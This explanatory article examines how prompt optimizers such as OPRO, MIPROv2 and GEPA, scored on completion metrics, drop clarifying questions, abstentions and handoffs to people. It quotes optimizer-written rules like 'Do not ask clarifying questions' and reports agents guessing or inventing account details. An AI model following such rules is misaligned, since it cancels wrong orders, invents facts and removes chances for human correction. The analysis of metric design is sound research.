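# Prompt optimizers that learn to suppress refusals and clarifying questions

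## What is a prompt optimizer, and what are refusals, clarifying questions and handoffs?

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites a language model's instructions, tests each version on sample tasks and keeps the one that scores best. Developers use these programs to tune chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents without retraining the model. Many scores count only finished tasks, so an agent gets no credit for refusing a request, asking the customer what they meant or passing the case to a colleague, even when that was the right thing to do.

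An online shop might tune its support agent's prompt to raise the share of tickets resolved. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* defines a resolution as a conversation that the AI agent completes without handing it to a human or opening a work item, and it excludes conversations in which the agent replies that it cannot help. Under Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, customers pay only for requests that the AI agent resolves without escalating to staff. Both are billing units, but a shop could easily adopt one as its target. Suppose the optimizer compares two prompts on the same forty tickets, one that sends disputed charges to the billing team and one that has the agent settle them itself. Every ticket sent to billing counts as unresolved, so the second prompt scores higher if the agent settles even a few disputes correctly and does as well on the rest.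 The optimizer then keeps that prompt, and the agent stops passing disputes to staff even though nobody at the shop decided that it should.

The shop is invented, but optimizers have written rules like this. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran three optimizers on agent benchmarks and printed some of the resulting instructions in full. One was GEPA, which uses a language model to read logs of the agent's runs and rewrite the instructions based on them. Starting from "Solve the task.", GEPA produced a ten-point procedure for τ³-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Point nine tells the agent not to transfer a customer merely because "an answer is uncertain, or the user requests a human", as long as the issue is in scope and policy still allows a solution. It requires a transfer when policy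 demands one or the agent cannot handle the task. For AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, the second sentence of GEPA's instructions was "Do not ask clarifying questions."

These two texts show that optimizers do write such rules, but not whether the rules raised the score. Zhou and colleagues mention a simulated user for τ³-bench but not for AutomationBench, so there may have been nobody to answer questions on the workflow tasks, and the instruction may simply describe that setting. The prompt containing the transfer rule brought no gain on fresh τ³-bench tasks. An optimizer can also keep a rule by luck. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, with at most 30 tasks to compare prompts on, an optimizer that keeps the best of several candidates would report gains of the usual size even if all the candidates were identical.

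### The parts of the problem

Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, give the standard formal statement. The task model is the model whose prompt changes while its weights stay fixed. The search starts from a seed prompt, which a person or another model has written. The dev set is the small collection of tasks on which the optimizer compares candidates, and the metric is the function that turns one output, or one whole run of an agent, into a number. The goal is the prompt with the highest average metric on the dev set:

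$$\rho^{*} = \arg\max_{\rho}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(M(\rho \oplus x_i)\big)$$

Here *M* is the task model, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tasks in the dev set, *ρ* ⊕ *x* is the prompt joined to a task, and *f* is the metric. There are far too many possible prompts to solve this exactly, so an optimizer proposes some candidates, scores them, keeps the good ones and repeats. DSPy is an open-source library for building programs out of language-model calls, and its *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* describes the process as "run your program many times, keep the version that scores best". DSPy needs only a program, a metric and as few as five or ten sample inputs. By DSPy's estimate, a typical simple run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes.

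The formula affects whether a model defers to people in two ways. First, the developer's priorities influence which prompt is selected only through *f* and the choice of tasks. Second, the same prompt is used for every task. If a new sentence makes the model succeed on three more tasks but fail one it used to pass, the average rises and the optimizer keeps the sentence, regardless of which task the model now fails.

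### Four ways of deferring

Deferral covers four things a model can do instead of carrying out a request. Each can be right or needless, depending on the case.

In a refusal, an agent declines a request because carrying it out would be harmful or against the rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of τ³-bench, includes an example of a good refusal. A customer asks to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent declines, then explains that it can cancel the ticket and book another because the booking is less than a day old. Researchers call a needless refusal an over-refusal. For example, a garden shop's agent might refuse to explain how to kill moss on a patio because the question contains the word "kill".

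Abstention is declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. An agent is right to abstain when it finds no restocking date in the records and tells the customer so. Whether an abstention is right or needless can change during optimization, as in an example from *Optimize agents*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The sample agent can check whether a number is prime. Two of its three test questions ask whether a number is "good" or "bad", terms that its instructions do not define, so "I can't answer that" is a fair reply at first. The expected answers reveal the missing rule (primes are bad), and the sample optimized prompt adds it, along with the line "Do not state you cannot answer such questions." Once the agent has the definition, abstaining on those questions is needless. But all three test questions have an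 answer, so the test set would not show the damage if the prompt banned abstaining more broadly.

An agent asks a clarifying question to get missing information from the user before it acts. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", the agent should ask which one to cancel. If the customer has already given the order number, asking for it wastes time. A question usually pauses the work, while a refusal often ends it, and this difference affects how a benchmark scores them.

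A handoff passes the case to a person, often through a tool that the model can call. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent* shows developers how to create a handoff tool and register it with their model. A customer who reports that a stranger has logged in and changed the delivery address belongs with the fraud team, but one who has forgotten a password does not need a person if the agent has a working reset tool. GEPA's point nine seems aimed at unnecessary transfers like the password case, and much of it is reasonable customer-service advice. However, its wording also covers cases where the agent is unsure of its answer, and uncertainty is one of the better reasons to hand a case to a person.

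### One zero for all of them

A completion score is a metric that gives credit only for a finished, correct task. The metric description that Zhou and colleagues gave SkillAdam, another of their three optimizers, sets the score at 1 if the benchmark's checker judged the task completed and 0 otherwise, and includes the sentence "There is no partial credit." Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers developers a similar template in *Define evaluation methods*. It compares each output with a reference answer, ignoring capitalization, awards 1.0 for a match and 0.0 for anything else, and averages the results. If the reference answer is "14 March", the reply "the records don't give a date" scores 0.0, the same as a wrong date.

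So sending the fraud case to the fraud team scores zero, as does sending the forgotten password there or issuing a refund to the wrong account. An optimizer can't use this score to cut needless deferrals while keeping the right ones. Because a deferral already gets the lowest score, a prompt that replaces it with an attempt can't lower the score on that task and may raise it. How strongly this favours answering depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how heavily the metric penalizes errors.

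Whether a metric works as a completion score depends on the tasks as well as the scoring rule. τ-bench scores each run 1 or 0, as a completion score would, but it can reward a proper refusal. To score 1, a run must leave the database identical to one that the benchmark's makers annotated in advance, and the agent's messages must contain certain required facts. The makers wrote each task to have a single outcome under company policy, so when policy forbids a request, the annotated database leaves out the forbidden change, and an agent that declines properly can score 1. The agent can also ask questions and still finish, because a simulated customer replies, but asking does not itself add to the score. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can process a return without the explicit confirmation that policy requires and still score 1. Under the exact-match template, abstaining is rewarded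 only on questions for which the developer has entered "unanswerable" as the reference answer.

Many developers will not write their own metric. AWS's default is a language-model judge that grades accuracy, completeness and quality of expression from 0 to 3 and combines the grades in a weighted sum. None of these criteria covers deferring. The judge could still grade a well-placed refusal as accurate, particularly if the reference answer is also a refusal. But its instructions define completeness as fully addressing the question and treat explanation as unnecessary unless the task asks for it, so a reply that explains why it cannot help probably loses points both for being incomplete and for the explanation. AWS recommends that developers define their own evaluation instead.

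### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct, stop or redirect it. A corrigible agent leaves people a real chance to step in, and does not work around them when they do.

People get that chance when they interrupt the agent or when the agent stops on its own to raise something with them. The stop button is part of the software around the model, so it works whatever the prompt contains. Stopping on its own is the model's behaviour, which a prompt can change.

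The best figures on how often each happens come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its stops increased faster than their interruptions as tasks got harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to seek approval before an action. As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more. They let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions at first and in more than 40% by their 750th session, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that stops by the agent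 are "an important kind of oversight", but warns that some may be badly timed or unnecessary. The study covers one company's product, used almost entirely for software work, but it suggests why corrigibility in a language-model agent shows up mostly as deferral, since the agent's own questions give people their most frequent chance to redirect the work.

A model can defer, in the sense of declining a request, without being corrigible. For example, it might refuse its operator's instruction to shut down.

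### Optimizers in use in 2026

The large cloud companies now sell metric-driven prompt optimization as a standard feature. According to Google Cloud's *Optimize agent prompts* (last revised September 2026), developers on its agent platform can use a single command to run GEPA, which refines an agent's main instructions against the developer's own test suite. Amazon added a comparable service in May 2026. It takes a prompt, sample inputs and a metric, then rewrites the prompt in a feedback loop for up to five models at once, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces new advanced prompt optimization and migration tool*. The monitoring company Datadog runs the same loop on its customers' applications, as described in its *Prompt Optimization*.

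Some products called prompt optimizers don't fit the definition. Of Google Cloud's three, only the "data-driven" one scores candidate prompts on labelled samples. One of the others improves a single prompt on the spot, and the other works from examples of unsatisfactory responses. OpenAI announced in its guide *Prompt optimizer* that it was retiring its dataset-backed version. The evaluation platform behind that version is due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI now directs the platform's users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. The guide also advises developers to review every optimized prompt by hand before putting it into production.

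Showing that prompt optimizers are available is easier than showing that companies use them. GEPA's *Showcase*, a list maintained by the project itself, includes Databricks, Dropbox and Microsoft, but many of its entries don't involve agents that talk to customers. The closest match to the shop is Nubank, a bank whose support agents serve a user base of more than 100 million. Nubank applied GEPA to the prompts of the language-model judges that grade those agents, then used the judges' scores to guide changes to the agents' own prompts.

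## How does an optimizer search, and where are deferrals lost?

An optimizer can lose a deferral when it scores prompts, by eliminating one that makes the agent ask questions, or when it writes new ones, if its input includes no case where asking was right. The main designs differ in how this happens, which is easiest to see by following one ticket through each.

Suppose the online shop wants its agent to read a cancellation request and return the number of the order to cancel. One customer has two open orders, 4471 and 4478, and writes only "cancel my order". When the ticket first came in, an employee asked which order the customer meant and learned it was 4478, so the shop's records give that number as the correct output. The metric awards 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else, which is also how DSPy's *Tutorial* on extracting information from support messages grades a message's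 sentiment. The tickets are old, so no customer can answer questions during the search.

The dev set contains 40 requests. In 10 of them the customer has several open orders and doesn't say which one to cancel. The seed prompt tells the agent to ask in such cases, and it might compare with two alternatives like this:

| Prompt | 30 clear tickets | 10 ambiguous tickets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if unclear (seed) | 28 right, 2 wrong | 10 questions | 70% |
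| Pick the latest order if unclear | 28 right, 2 wrong | 6 right, 4 wrong | 85% |
| Ask if in any doubt at all | 26 right, 4 questions | 10 questions | 65% |

The pick-the-latest prompt wins easily, although on the ambiguous tickets it cancels the wrong order for four customers.

### OPRO: imitating the high scorers

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), in which one language model writes instructions for another. The writing model receives a meta-prompt that lists the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, from worst to best, and shows three sample tasks with their correct outputs. It ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and "has a score as high as possible". At each step, OPRO submits the meta-prompt eight times to get eight new instructions, scores each one on the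 training tasks and adds the results to the record. It runs for 200 steps by default.

In one test on grade-school maths problems, the search started from the prompt "Let's solve the problem", with which the model got about 60% of a training sample right. At step 107, the search found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which raised the score to 80%.

In the shop's case, the three prompts from the table would enter the meta-prompt in order of score (65, 70, 85), with the pick-the-latest prompt last, closest to the request for a new instruction. Yang and colleagues found that this ordering worked better than the reverse or a random one, possibly because models imitate text near the end of their input. The next eight instructions will therefore probably resemble the pick-the-latest prompt. Once 20 instructions have scored above 70%, the seed prompt drops off the list,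 which could happen within three steps at eight new instructions per step. After that, the writing model may have no example of an instruction that allows questions.

The writing model never receives the agent's question either, because OPRO passes on scores without the replies that earned them. If the lamp ticket is one of the three sample tasks, it appears as a request followed by "4478". The meta-prompt also includes the rule "your output is wrong if your output is different from the given output". By that definition the agent's question is an error, and nothing in the meta-prompt shows that an employee had to ask the same question to get the answer.

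An optimizer can also drop an instruction for reasons that have nothing to do with questions. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on the maths test, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%. With differences that large, the surrounding words can determine whether the optimizer keeps a sentence about asking customers. Yang and colleagues tested OPRO on maths and reasoning tasks with fixed reference answers, so their results don't show how often an optimizer would drop such a sentence from a support agent's prompt.

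### BootstrapFewShot: examples from successful runs

DSPy's early optimizers worked mainly on examples. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) described BootstrapFewShot, which leaves the instruction alone and adds worked examples to the prompt. ("Few-shot" means the prompt includes a few examples.) It is still DSPy's recommended starting point for developers who have only about ten examples.

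BootstrapFewShot takes a task from the training set, runs the program on it and records the input and output of every model call along the way. The metric then scores the final output. If the run passes, the recorded steps become candidate examples, and if it fails, the optimizer discards them. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, write the test as

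$$\mu(\Phi(x), x') \geq \lambda$$

where Φ is the program, *x* the task, *x*′ the reference answer or other information for grading, μ the metric and λ the threshold for passing. The developer doesn't have to label the intermediate steps, because the optimizer assumes that a run with a good final result also had good steps.

When the agent reaches the lamp ticket, it asks which order to cancel. The metric returns 0, the run misses the threshold, and the question never becomes an example. By default, DSPy allows up to four examples from successful runs, and here each would show a request followed by an order number. The seed prompt still includes its sentence about asking, but none of the examples shows the agent asking. This discourages questions less strongly than a written rule against them would, and the effect probably depends on how closely the task model follows examples that depart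 from an instruction.

Allowing retries makes the problem worse. By default, the optimizer tries each training task once, but a developer can allow more attempts. These use a higher sampling temperature so that the agent's replies vary more, and the optimizer accepts the first attempt that passes. On the lamp ticket, the agent might ask a clarifying question on its first attempt and guess 4478 on its second. The optimizer would discard the question and store the lucky guess as an example of good work.

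BootstrapFewShot removes runs that end in a question, but it can keep a question if the run continues and passes. If the developer provides a simulated customer who answers "the lamp", the agent could then return 4478 and pass, and the recorded steps would include the question. The prompt can also include up to 16 labelled examples taken directly from the training set. If the developer has labelled the lamp ticket "ask which order", that example can enter the prompt without being filtered.

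### MIPROv2: combining examples with instructions

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built MIPRO to choose instructions and examples together. DSPy now offers a later version, MIPROv2, which works the same way. MIPRO first collects several sets of examples from successful runs, as BootstrapFewShot does. A language model then writes a batch of candidate instructions. MIPRO can give this model a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the successful runs, and earlier prompts with their scores.

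The last stage is a Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to estimate which choices are likely to do well. MIPRO picks one instruction and one set of examples, scores the combination on a small random batch of tasks and updates its estimates. It picks again, favouring choices that have appeared in high-scoring combinations. It periodically scores the leading combinations on the full training set, and at the end it returns the best of those.

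On the lamp ticket, the pass threshold removes the agent's question from the examples, just as in BootstrapFewShot. This also affects the instructions, because every successful run the writing model reads ends in an order number, so the model will tend to describe the job as finding one. Some of its instructions may still tell the agent to ask, perhaps because the seed prompt did. In the Bayesian search, combinations with those instructions would average about 70% and the pick-the-latest combinations about 85%, so the search would gradually stop choosing the ones that ask. A small batch with few ambiguous tickets might hide the difference for a while, but the full training set would reveal it.

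The Bayesian search can also only choose from a fixed list of candidates. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot use what it learns to improve them. In experiments from 2025, MIPROv2's most thorough preset produced 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, which makes 324 combinations for a program with a single prompt. If none of the 18 instructions mentions asking clarifying questions, all 324 combinations lack that rule.

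Losing the instruction may matter more than losing the example. Across seven tasks, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that optimizing examples often brought the largest gains, but that instructions became more important for tasks with conditional rules. "Ask if there is more than one open order" is such a rule, and a few examples could illustrate it only if they included both a case where the agent asks and one where it doesn't.

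### GEPA: writing rules from failures

OPRO's writing model sees only scores, and MIPRO's learns mostly from successes. GEPA's also reads the logs of failed runs. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set, which the model will learn from, and a selection set, which serves only to compare prompts. Score the seed prompt on the selection set.
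2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch from the feedback set. DSPy uses three tasks by default.
3. Show a language model the current prompt, the logs of these runs, their scores and any written feedback from the metric, and have it write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score has gone up, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise discard it.
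5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Suppose the batch in step 2 contains the lamp ticket and two clear requests. The agent gets the clear ones right and asks about the lamp, so it scores two out of three. The log passed to the model in step 3, which GEPA's designers call the reflecting model, includes the agent's question. How the model interprets that question depends on the feedback. If the metric returns only a number, DSPy supplies the sentence "This trajectory got a score of" followed by the number, here zero. The model then has to infer what went wrong, and the obvious difference from the other two runs is that this reply contains no order number. If the feedback is "expected 4478", it shows that an answer existed, and the model may look for a way to reach it.

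The reflection prompt encourages the model to turn such cases into rules. It instructs the model to work out a detailed description of the task, gather "niche and domain specific factual information" that may not be available to the agent later, and write down any general strategy the agent used. These instructions make sense for most errors. In this case, though, the lamp was the newer of the two orders, so the model could easily mistake one customer's choice for company practice and conclude that this shop cancels the latest order when a customer doesn't specify. With the new rule, the agent scores three out of three on the same batch, and the revised prompt joins the pool.

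By default, DSPy skips perfect scores during reflection. A deferral never gets a perfect completion score, so deferrals reach the reflecting model only as failures to correct.

Written feedback can partly counter this. Agrawal and colleagues point out that developers can attach human explanations to training tasks for the reflecting model to read. The shop could add "the customer's request is ambiguous, so asking is correct" to the lamp ticket, and the model would probably keep the rule about asking. But the explanation doesn't change step 4, which accepts or rejects prompts by score alone. A revision that preserves the question still scores two out of three on this batch, even though it follows the explanation, while one that guesses correctly passes.

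GEPA's way of picking prompts in step 2 looks as though it should protect unusual strategies. An optimizer that always revises its highest scorer can get stuck, so GEPA also keeps prompts that achieve the best score on at least one task in the selection set. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates. Writing *s*ᵢ(*p*) for the score of prompt *p* on task *i*, prompt *p* dominates prompt *q* if

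$$s_i(p) \geq s_i(q)\ \text{for every task } i, \quad \text{and}\quad s_i(p) > s_i(q)\ \text{for at least one.}$$

GEPA picks a prompt to revise at random from those remaining, favouring prompts that are best on more tasks. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, this method improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimizer always revised the highest-scoring prompt.

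Under a completion score, however, a question earns zero, so asking can at most tie for best on a task that every other prompt also fails. If the seed prompt and the pick-the-latest prompt solve the same 28 clear tickets, the pick-the-latest prompt dominates because it does better on six of the ambiguous ones. GEPA then stops revising the seed prompt. If the seed prompt happens to solve one clear ticket that the other misses, GEPA keeps it, including its sentence about asking, as a candidate for revision. That sentence would survive only because of an unrelated ticket, and GEPA would still return the prompt with the higher average at the end.

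None of these optimizers needs a component designed to stop the agent from asking questions. BootstrapFewShot drops the question by comparing two numbers, and MIPROv2's search relies on a statistical estimate. OPRO and GEPA use language models to write prompts, and those models could in principle be biased for or against asking questions. But even if a model kept proposing prompts with careful rules about when to ask, those prompts would lose to the pick-the-latest prompt as long as the metric gave no credit for questions.

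### What a rewriting model takes from feedback

A closely related method, TextGrad, has a model criticize an output, turns that criticism into suggestions for the prompt, and treats the suggestions like a gradient, the quantity that ordinary training uses to adjust a model's weights. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods learn from the content of the feedback. They optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, and in some runs they gave the optimizer wrong reference answers.

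Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three datasets. Accuracy should have dropped if the optimizer were learning from individual questions. They think the most likely explanation is that the optimizers mostly improve the format of replies and add general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding "unknown".

That last piece of advice is a rule against abstaining, and an optimizer could learn it from a wrong reference answer as well as from a right one, since both imply that the developer expected an answer. This is a risk in the logic puzzles, which ask which characters are telling the truth. For some characters the puzzle leaves this undetermined, so a blanket ban on "unknown" would rule out a correct reply. But Melcer and colleagues only say they believe this explanation of their results, and they didn't test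 GEPA. Some of their comparisons also use only five runs per setting, too few to detect moderate effects.

### Questions that don't fit the output format

A clarifying question may never reach the metric. A DSPy program declares its inputs and outputs in advance. The shop's program might take a message and a list of open orders and return a field called "order number". If the agent replies "Which order would you like to cancel?" in plain text, the software that reads its output won't find that field.

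When the first reply fails, DSPy by default asks the model to answer again in JSON, a stricter format for structured data. The agent might then guess the order number, perhaps correctly, or put its question in the order-number field. If the field accepts any text, the metric compares the question with 4478, finds no match and scores it 0. If the field accepts only numbers, the reply fails again and the program raises an error. When an error interrupts the evaluation of an example, DSPy assigns a default score of 0.0, so a sensible question can get the same score as a crash. Developers can change this default.

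In GEPA, too, the output format can hide a clarifying question. DSPy's version also scores failed examples 0.0 by default, and it leaves formatting failures out of the feedback unless the developer chooses to include them. The reflecting model may therefore never see the question, even though the prompt lost a point for it. A revised prompt that always produces an order number can regain that point.

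BootstrapFewShot also excludes such a reply. Khattab and colleagues specify that an example must satisfy the metric and match the declared inputs and outputs. DSPy also stops the run when errors reach a limit, so a developer whose agent keeps asking questions in plain text has a practical reason to forbid them before the optimizer does.

Much of this depends on how the developer designs the program. Khattab and colleagues' original version treated fields as free text unless the developer specified another type, and a question fits in a free-text field called "reply". The shop could also add a separate field for questions to the customer. Either design would let the question reach the metric, which would then have to score it favorably.

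### How well these methods work now

Optimizers have improved since OPRO, and GEPA has done particularly well. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with older methods on six benchmarks covering maths, fact-finding, following instructions and protecting private data. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the task model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, the gains were 9.6 points for GEPA and 2.6 for MIPROv2. None of the benchmarks involved a conversation with a customer.

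In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested customer service using τ²-bench, the version between τ-bench and τ³-bench. Their task model was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off. GEPA raised the success rate from 39.3% to 60.7% on a spreadsheet benchmark and from 56.7% to 74.0% on text-based household tasks. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the rate rose from 32.5% to 39.2%, or to 46.7% when GEPA had a separate set of tasks for selection. On telecom support, it fell slightly from 19.2% to 17.5%, or to 15.8% with the separate set. With 40 test tasks and three runs, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

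GEPA also had a small search budget. Singh and colleagues allowed it 120 scored runs, while Agrawal and colleagues used about 1,800 to 7,000. On telecom, scoring the seed prompt on all 50 training tasks would take 50 of the 120 runs, and accepting one revision would take another 56 with batches of three. But doubling the telecom budget produced exactly the same prompt.

In 16 of the 50 telecom runs, the agent made up a detail that it needed to look up the customer's account, when it should normally have asked the customer. GEPA's prompts never addressed this error. Singh and colleagues attribute this to GEPA reading only a few logs at a time. That is only part of the explanation, because an error that common would appear in about two-thirds of random batches of three logs. A model reading three logs could notice the invented detail but couldn't tell how often it happened.

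In their other example, which is harder to explain away, some telecom tickets required a payment as well as a repair to the customer's device, but none of the 50 training runs included a payment. GEPA wrote a rule for the device and none for the payment. Questions that the agent should have asked but didn't are missing from the logs in the same way, so the reflecting model has to think of them itself. It can remove a question that the agent did ask in a run that scored zero, because that question is in the log.

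Singh and colleagues' own method has a coding agent read all the logs at once and write a single new prompt. It found both telecom problems and raised the success rate to 39.2%. The method never scores competing prompts, so it has no selection step that could remove a rule about asking questions. But Singh and colleagues tell the coding agent to write rules that make the prompted agent "more token/step-efficient" as well as more accurate, and a clarifying question adds a step. They also list "when not to give up" among the decisions that a prompt can settle in advance. In telecom support, such a rule could stop an agent from abandoning a solvable repair, but it could also stop the agent from handing over a case that needs a person.

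## When does a score make answering pay better than deferring?

In the shop's example, the pick-the-latest prompt won because a correct guess earned a point and a question earned nothing. A metric that rewarded deferring or penalized errors could have reversed that result. The size of the reward or penalty needed depends on how often the agent guesses correctly.

### The threshold

Suppose a metric gives 1 for a correct result, *d* for a deferral and −*w* for a wrong result. An attempt with a chance *p* of being right then earns, on average,

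$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-w) = p(1+w) - w$$

Acting pays better than deferring when this is more than *d*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{d+w}{1+w}$$

A completion score sets both *d* and *w* to zero. The threshold is then also zero, so an attempt with any chance of success is worth more than deferring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a random guess on a multiple-choice test scores better on average than declining. With four options, the guess is worth an average of a quarter of a point.

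A developer may want the agent to act only when its chance of success is above some threshold *t*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the error penalty that achieves this when deferring earns nothing: *w* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs 9. The developer could instead leave errors unpunished and award *t* points for every deferral. The same researchers' follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows that one scheme is a rescaled version of the other. An optimizer would therefore rank prompts in the same order under both.

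| Right | Wrong | Deferral | Acting pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 75% |

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read printed characters, some of which were too smudged to identify. His 1957 paper, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, weighted the consequences of each decision in advance and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The version in his 1970 paper, now called "Chow's rule", rejects a case when the best guess is not probable enough. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*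 (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where it is enough to establish that the probability is above 80%, without estimating its exact value.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare language models. They call a completion score "binary" grading and prove that abstaining is never the best response under it. Some response must be correct, so at least one attempt has a chance above zero of earning credit, while an abstention has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They also list requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit under binary grading.

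The proof assumes that some attempt would pass. If every attempt at a task fails, as with a question that has no answer, attempts and deferrals both score zero. An optimizer can therefore still add "always give an answer" to the prompt if that helps on other tasks.

The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, which may discourage abstention more than binary grading does. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4. If a wrong answer scores higher than a deferral, the confidence threshold for answering drops below zero, and the agent does better by answering even when its answer is certain to be wrong. The same could happen with any judge that grades completeness or style alongside accuracy,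 including the AWS default.

### An example with 100 tasks

An optimizer doesn't know *p* for any task, so the threshold works through the average scores of whole prompts.

Suppose a dev set has 90 ordinary tasks and 10 that call for a clarifying question, and the score gives no credit for asking. With prompt A, the agent asks on all 10, but also asks unnecessarily on 9 ordinary tasks. It solves 80% of the other 81, for an average total of 64.8. With prompt B, the agent never asks. It does equally well on those 81 tasks, solves half of the 9 (4.5) and guesses right on 3 of the 10, for a total of 72.3.

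| Metric | Prompt A | Prompt B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion score | 64.8 | 72.3 | B |
| Full credit for the 10 right questions | 74.8 | 72.3 | A |
| Penalty of 0.5 per error | 56.7 | 58.5 | B |
| Penalty of 1 per error | 48.6 | 44.6 | A |

B gets the higher completion score, although it makes 27.7 errors to A's 16.2. With a penalty of *w* per error, A scores higher when 64.8 − 16.2*w* is more than 72.3 − 27.7*w*, which happens once *w* exceeds about 0.65. The threshold formula gives the same result. B is right on 7.5 of the 19 tasks where the two prompts differ, or 39.5%, and a penalty of about 0.65 puts the threshold at 39.5%.

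The penalty acts on the average over those 19 tasks, so it can't separate the questions the agent needed to ask from the ones it didn't. Suppose the optimizer also proposes prompt C, which has the agent ask on the 10 tasks that call for it and attempt everything else. At a penalty of 0.7, C scores 54.8, ahead of A at 53.5 and B at 52.9. But the optimizer can choose C only if its writing model proposes it. Above a penalty of 1, A beats C because the agent gets only half of the 9 ordinary tasks right, and attempting them then lowers its expected score.

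Credit for right questions separates the two kinds, but only if someone has labelled the tasks where asking is correct. The credit also has to be large. A gives up the 3 lucky guesses and the 4.5 ordinary tasks by asking, so each of its 10 right questions must earn more than 0.75 points for A to beat B. With half credit, A scores 69.8 and B still wins. Even with full credit, A leads by only 2.5 points. If each task's outcome were an independent draw, B would still come out ahead about three times in ten by chance.

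The assumed success rate of 3 guesses in 10 may also be too low. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for a user, includes 28 tasks where the agent should clarify which item the user means. One model, Terra, reached the correct final state in 23 of them. Reviewers of the logs found that in 20 of those 23, it had picked an item while at least two were still plausible and would have required different choices. With at least 20 successful guesses in 28 tasks, guessing would score higher than deferring under any penalty below 2.5.

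Real models show the same reversal as prompts A and B. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty of just 0.09 per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

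Kalai and colleagues then told both models that they would be graded with no penalty for errors and should never abstain. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini, and its errors rose to 76.7%. The researchers wrote that instruction, but an optimizer that scored prompts on accuracy would have kept it because it raised accuracy by 5.8 points. If the score had deducted slightly more than 0.1 per error, the optimizer would have rejected it.

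Another test made four leading models of the time more cautious by having them answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy for all four, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a penalty of 1 per error, the same change raised all four scores, from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. A developer would have rejected the cautious version if selecting on accuracy and adopted it if selecting on the penalized score.

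### A dev set with nothing to ask about

Credit for right questions has no effect if no task in the dev set calls for a question. With only the 90 ordinary tasks, A solves 72% and B solves 77%, so B wins just as it would under a completion score. A penalty can still change the result, but only if it exceeds 1, because B is right on half of the tasks where the two prompts differ.

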